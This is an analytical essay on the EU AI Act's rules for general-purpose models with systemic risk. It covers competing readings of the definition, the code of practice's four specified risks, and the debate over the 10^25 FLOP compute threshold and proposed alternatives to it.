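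Recital 111 counts against Hacker and colleagues' view, since it treats a model with high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risks. Article 52(2) supports their view better. It lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite its capabilities, which would be pointless if such capabilities always meant systemic risk. The provisions are consistent if capabilities are enough to classify a model at first and the provider then has to show that the risk is absent. On that reading, the Commission need not prove a specific risk before the duties apply. Safeguards alone might not persuade the Commission that the risk is absent, because recital 110 counts the possibility of removing them as a factor in the risk.

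### Three readings of "specific to"

The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" determines which harms the definition covers. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read it:

1. **The category of risk is specific to the most advanced models.** Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks, disinformation or bioterrorism.
2. **The level of risk is specific to them.** A risk qualifies if the combination of its probability and severity is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
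3. **The capability is present in them, but not only in them.** Text generation would then be a high-impact capability, and false statements or large-scale discrimination could qualify as systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading prevails. It fits Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and recital 110, under which systemic risk increases with capability. The third reading is hard to reconcile with Article 51, because comparing models with the frontier and setting a compute threshold would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. The Commission's guidelines also reserve the term for the most advanced models.

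Under the second reading, a weapons risk is systemic if a frontier model gives an attacker substantially more help than older models do. The signatories of the open letter that Uuk describes make this kind of claim about hacking. They argue that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities in 2026. A risk that is equally high in old and new models does not qualify, however serious it is.

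This makes it difficult to classify hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for GPT-4. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk is hardly specific to them. The remaining errors may be more convincing and therefore more harmful, but Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow basis for including hallucinations.

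Hacker and colleagues are more confident about discrimination, although the evidence is mixed. Some research finds that training reduces explicit bias in larger models, while other work finds that implicit bias grows with size in Llama and OpenAI models. They add that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more, so biased outputs do more damage. However, wide use is a matter of reach, and Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to capabilities. They also argue that environmental damage qualifies because the most advanced models consume the most energy, but this risk isn't specific to capabilities either. Energy use depends on how developers train and run a model, and it can differ greatly between two equally capable models.

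### Old models, new models and the market

Hacker and colleagues regard tying systemic risk to the most advanced models as a conceptual error, because some harms can spread through society without high-impact capabilities. Image models far behind the frontier can produce sexualised fake pictures of real people on a large scale, and old AI software in banks can cause repeated failures.

They also object that a model can leave the class when better ones appear, even though its users and dangers remain the same. If progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. The Act's procedures reduce this problem. A model above 10^25 FLOP remains subject to the presumption unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts the provider's arguments against classification. A designated model keeps its status until the Commission reassesses it. The provider can request a reassessment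 no sooner than six months after designation, and only for new reasons. The relative definition therefore matters most for models that enter the class because of their test results.

The definition also requires an impact on the "Union market". If this means economic impact, a provider could argue that damage to elections or to human dignity does not count unless it also affects trade. Some rights violations have clear economic effects, as when a biased hiring tool keeps qualified people out of jobs or a biased credit model keeps them from borrowing, but others do not. Hacker and colleagues prefer to treat the market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, so that serious damage to those rights is damage to the market. This reading fits the Act's stated aims but makes the market condition almost redundant, so they recommend deleting the condition.

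The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has no such condition, although it rests on the same treaty article on the internal market. Its systemic-risk duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess four groups of risk:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
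- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and well-being

A platform with outdated technology remains covered as long as it keeps its users. A test based on user numbers is easier to apply than a comparison with the most advanced models, but it would miss a dangerous model with few users.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that the whole financial system breaks down, typically because one bank's failure causes losses at others. EU law on financial supervision defines it as a risk of disruption that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The AI Act's definition, in Article 3(65), starts instead with models' capabilities and does not require a chain of failures. A model that helped one group build a biological weapon could carry systemic risk even if no other model or institution failed. If many banks relied on similar models with unremarkable capabilities,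 and those models all made the same mistake, the result would resemble a financial crisis but might fall outside the Act's definition.

### Reasons for a narrow class

Evaluations, risk assessments and security measures are costly, and legislators may reasonably limit them to a few models, as Hacker and colleagues accept. A limit can spare small companies, give providers a clear rule and focus enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. Hacker and colleagues want the Act to define systemic risk broadly and then state separately which models Article 55 covers, using thresholds such as compute, test results, release date or company size. Redrafting the Act could therefore meet part of their objection without extending the duties to every model that can cause widespread harm.

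Other EU rules cover some of the harms that the definition leaves out. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a new ban, effective from December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban includes "nudification" apps, whether or not they use an advanced model. The Digital Services Act applies when such images spread on a very large platform. Hallucinations are covered less consistently. Article 9 requires risk management for high-risk AI systems, and very large search engines must assess the effects of the AI features they add. An ordinary chatbot that regularly invents facts may fall under neither rule.

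### Four risks in the code of practice

The companies that have signed the code of practice work with a more concrete list. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), begins with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An appendix then specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
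- loss of control over models
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess these four risks. They must also look for other systemic risks among the five broad types, using the conditions in Article 3(65) and further characteristics such as how fast the harm occurs and how hard it is to reverse.

Hacker and colleagues describe the list as a compromise between negotiators who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. They argue that rights received less weight. None of the four specified risks concerns fundamental rights, apart from some overlap with harmful manipulation. Elsewhere, the code lists discrimination and hallucinations as factors that can give rise to systemic risk. A signatory must therefore assess hacking in every case, but first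 has to decide whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk.

Academic work covers a much wider range of systemic risks. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues selected 86 papers from 1,781 documents and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including discrimination, economic disruption, environmental harm and concentration of power. They recorded which risks the papers discussed but did not judge how plausible each one was, so their count does not show that the code should have specified more than four.

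The code's rules on serious incidents cover fundamental rights more clearly, but they require reporting only after the harm has occurred. Signatories must report a breach of EU obligations that protect these rights within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is two days. The code's glossary also gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. If discrimination by a particular model meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), its provider must assess and mitigate that risk under Article 55, even though it is not one of the code's four specified risks.

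## The 10^25 FLOP presumption and the dispute over it

No designations have been announced so far, so in practice a provider finds out whether Article 55 applies by checking its model's training compute against the 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51(2). The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must comply with the duties for models with systemic risk until it succeeds.

### What goes into the total

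Recital 111 includes compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment in the total measured against the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The European Commission's guidelines generalise this to all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This is broader than the count for the 10^23 criterion, which covers only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

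| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour | No |
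| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the provider discards the data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it includes the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten.

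### Two ways to estimate it

As with the 10^23 criterion, a provider can estimate the total training compute from its hardware or from the model's architecture, usually as 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the hardware method, using the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, such a run would take 16,000 chips about 55 days and would pass the threshold after about 15 days.

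The guidelines also allow other methods, with the same 30 per cent margin of error. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore be slightly above the 10^25 threshold.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate their total training compute before the large pre-training run. A provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle, because later training can push the total over the threshold.

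The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it. One reason for the early deadline, according to Recital 112 (on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* page), is that compliance may be harder to ensure once a developer has released a model as open source.

A provider that fails to notify risks a fine as well as designation. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025 and discussed their risk management with them in "technical compliance dialogues". The AI Office still prefers these dialogues, but since August 2026 it can also demand access to a model or have the model withdrawn from the market.

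### Contesting the classification

A provider that wants to use the exception in Article 52(2) must present its arguments in the notification. It can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities because it does not match the most advanced models, or that the model has such capabilities but poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

A provider arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities should submit benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, can submit forecasts, for example from smaller versions. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, training data, training techniques, expected use of tools and the amount of text the model can process at once. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with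 the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. A company that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 and forecast scores well below those of the most advanced models would have a reasonable case.

The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption because, in its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that its provider must keep assessing and mitigating. Safeguards can help the provider meet its obligations under Article 55. The Commission thus rejects the view of Hacker and colleagues that near-perfect safeguards would take a model out of the systemic-risk class.

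Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

### The case for counting compute

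Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave the first full defence of rules based on training compute. They start from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and people rely on them more, so their failures do more harm.

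Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training. Developers who reduce compute to avoid regulation usually end up with a weaker model. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small developers.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. They recommend using it as an initial filter that leads to notification, testing and risk assessment, and letting the results determine which safeguards a model needs. They consider the Act largely consistent with this. Article 55 requires mitigation for every model classified as having systemic risk, but the assessed risks determine how much is needed.

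They disagree with recital 111 and would leave fine-tuning out of the compute total, because scaling laws describe pre-training. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to pre-training compute, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The total may therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, whether or not it includes fine-tuning.

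### A number from 2023

The negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, when few models had passed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold. The threshold now also covers models trained with far less compute than the leading ones.

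A threshold is not wrong just because it is old. If a model of GPT-4's ability was dangerous in 2023, a new model of the same ability may be just as dangerous today. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Regulators might lower it as algorithms become more efficient, since less compute then yields the same capability. They might raise it if experience shows that the models just above it pose little risk, or if it starts to burden smaller companies. The relative definition in Article 3(64) is also a reason to raise it.

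### More capability from less compute

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists better efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them written by a private teacher with 400 billion parameters. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the teacher's text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is about a quarter of the threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP.

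In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns from scores for them. The provider counts the compute used for this training, but a modest amount can make a model much more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, concludes that such methods have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. It shares its main title and one author, Heim, with Heim and Koessler's paper. The study still describes compute as the best measure available before deployment, but recommends using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This makes the efficiency objection less serious, since the leading developers can use better algorithms too. The Act relies on designation to cover strong models below the threshold.

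A separate problem is that a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 can perform better if its operator allows it more inference compute, the compute spent when a model runs, because it works through a problem at length before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds, including the 10^26 FLOP line in a since-revoked US executive order, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

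A provider can't know before release how much inference compute its customers will buy, so that amount would make a poor early filter. The provider can still test the model with large amounts of inference compute. Such tests could support a designation or inform the risk assessment under Article 55, but they would not bring a model below 10^25 FLOP to the Commission's attention unless someone ran them.

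### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI counts 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP up to mid-2025, and another 22 that may exceed that threshold. The 33 models come from 12 developers, with 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Mistral, with two models, is the only EU developer. Epoch rates only nine of its estimates as high-precision. Where developers disclose too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

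Outsiders therefore cannot reliably check which providers should have notified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly criticizes compute rules in general for relying on figures that companies report themselves. The open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these figures. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing hardware and architecture estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

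Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number of models will grow. They project the world's total AI compute, assume that 30 to 40 per cent of it goes into training released models, and divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual counts all fell within the method's 90 per cent intervals. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

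| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals are cumulative, while the last column counts only one year's releases. For 2028 alone, the medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with 15 near the frontier. The forecast may be too high for the EU because some developers will not offer their models there. It may also be too low, since the underlying database covers only notable models.

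As more models are classified as having systemic risk, the burden on both companies and the regulator grows. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The burden is limited because the Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly, which keeps down the number of models in the class, and because a provider can apply some of its risk measures to all its models. Providers of weaker models can also contest their classification, but the Commission then has to examine each case.

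### Compute, reach and harm

Training compute does not indicate how many people will use a model or what they will do with it. Hacker and colleagues point out that only one of the criteria in Annex XIII concerns compute, yet the presumption depends on compute alone. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, sees such one-dimensional thresholds as a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technique.

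Nobody knows a model's reach before its release, when the filter has to be applied. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest adding user numbers later to catch the most widely used models. The Commission can already consider reach when it designates a model. Heim and Koessler leave dangerous models that use little compute partly to other rules. The protein model ESM3, which Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate, may be left uncovered as a result.

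### Efforts to revise the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act avoids a full legislative procedure, although the Parliament or the Council can block it. The article sets no timetable or formula, so the Commission largely decides when a change is necessary.

In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

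The Commission's plans for 2026 were ambiguous. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) describes an internal document from February that gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. LexisNexis' summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and adds that a low priority did not necessarily rule out adoption in 2026.

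Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. He also reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus did not change it, and the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a delegated act, a draft or a consultation on changing it.

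### Alternatives to the present line

The simplest change would be to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. On Kumar and Manning's median estimates, this would delay growth in the number of models above the threshold by about two years, because 24 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026, almost the same as the 23 above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so the Commission would soon have to raise the threshold again.

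Epoch's count gives numerical estimates for 25 models, of which only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold to that level would remove both of Mistral's models from the class, as the French government might wish, but it would also remove GPT-4o. Designation would become more important, because more capable models would fall below the threshold. Raising it would therefore be risky while the designation criteria have low priority.

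A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of new models it covers roughly stable and would fit the comparison in Article 3(64). However, a provider's duties would then depend on a competitor's compute, which is often secret. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator bases the threshold on the largest existing model and fixes it for three months, so that developers know which threshold applies. Training runs can last longer than three months, so a one-year period might be more practical. Kumar and Manning also note that a relative threshold makes less sense if the danger depends on a model's absolute amount of compute.

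Capability benchmarks would directly measure the capabilities on which classification under Article 51(1)(a) depends, and the Commission can add them by delegated act. They would catch distilled models and could take inference compute into account. But results are available only after training, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against using evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk. They would work better as a second check on models that already exceed the compute threshold, and on smaller models that the scientific panel suspects of matching the most capable ones.

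Legislators could also impose the duties on developers, for example on any company whose total spending on AI training exceeds a set amount. A company could then not avoid the duties by distilling a large model into a small one, and a few firms would account for most of the models covered. A small company with a dangerous model would not be covered unless the Commission could still designate individual models. This option would take the longest, because the duties in Article 55 apply model by model and the Commission cannot change that by delegated act.
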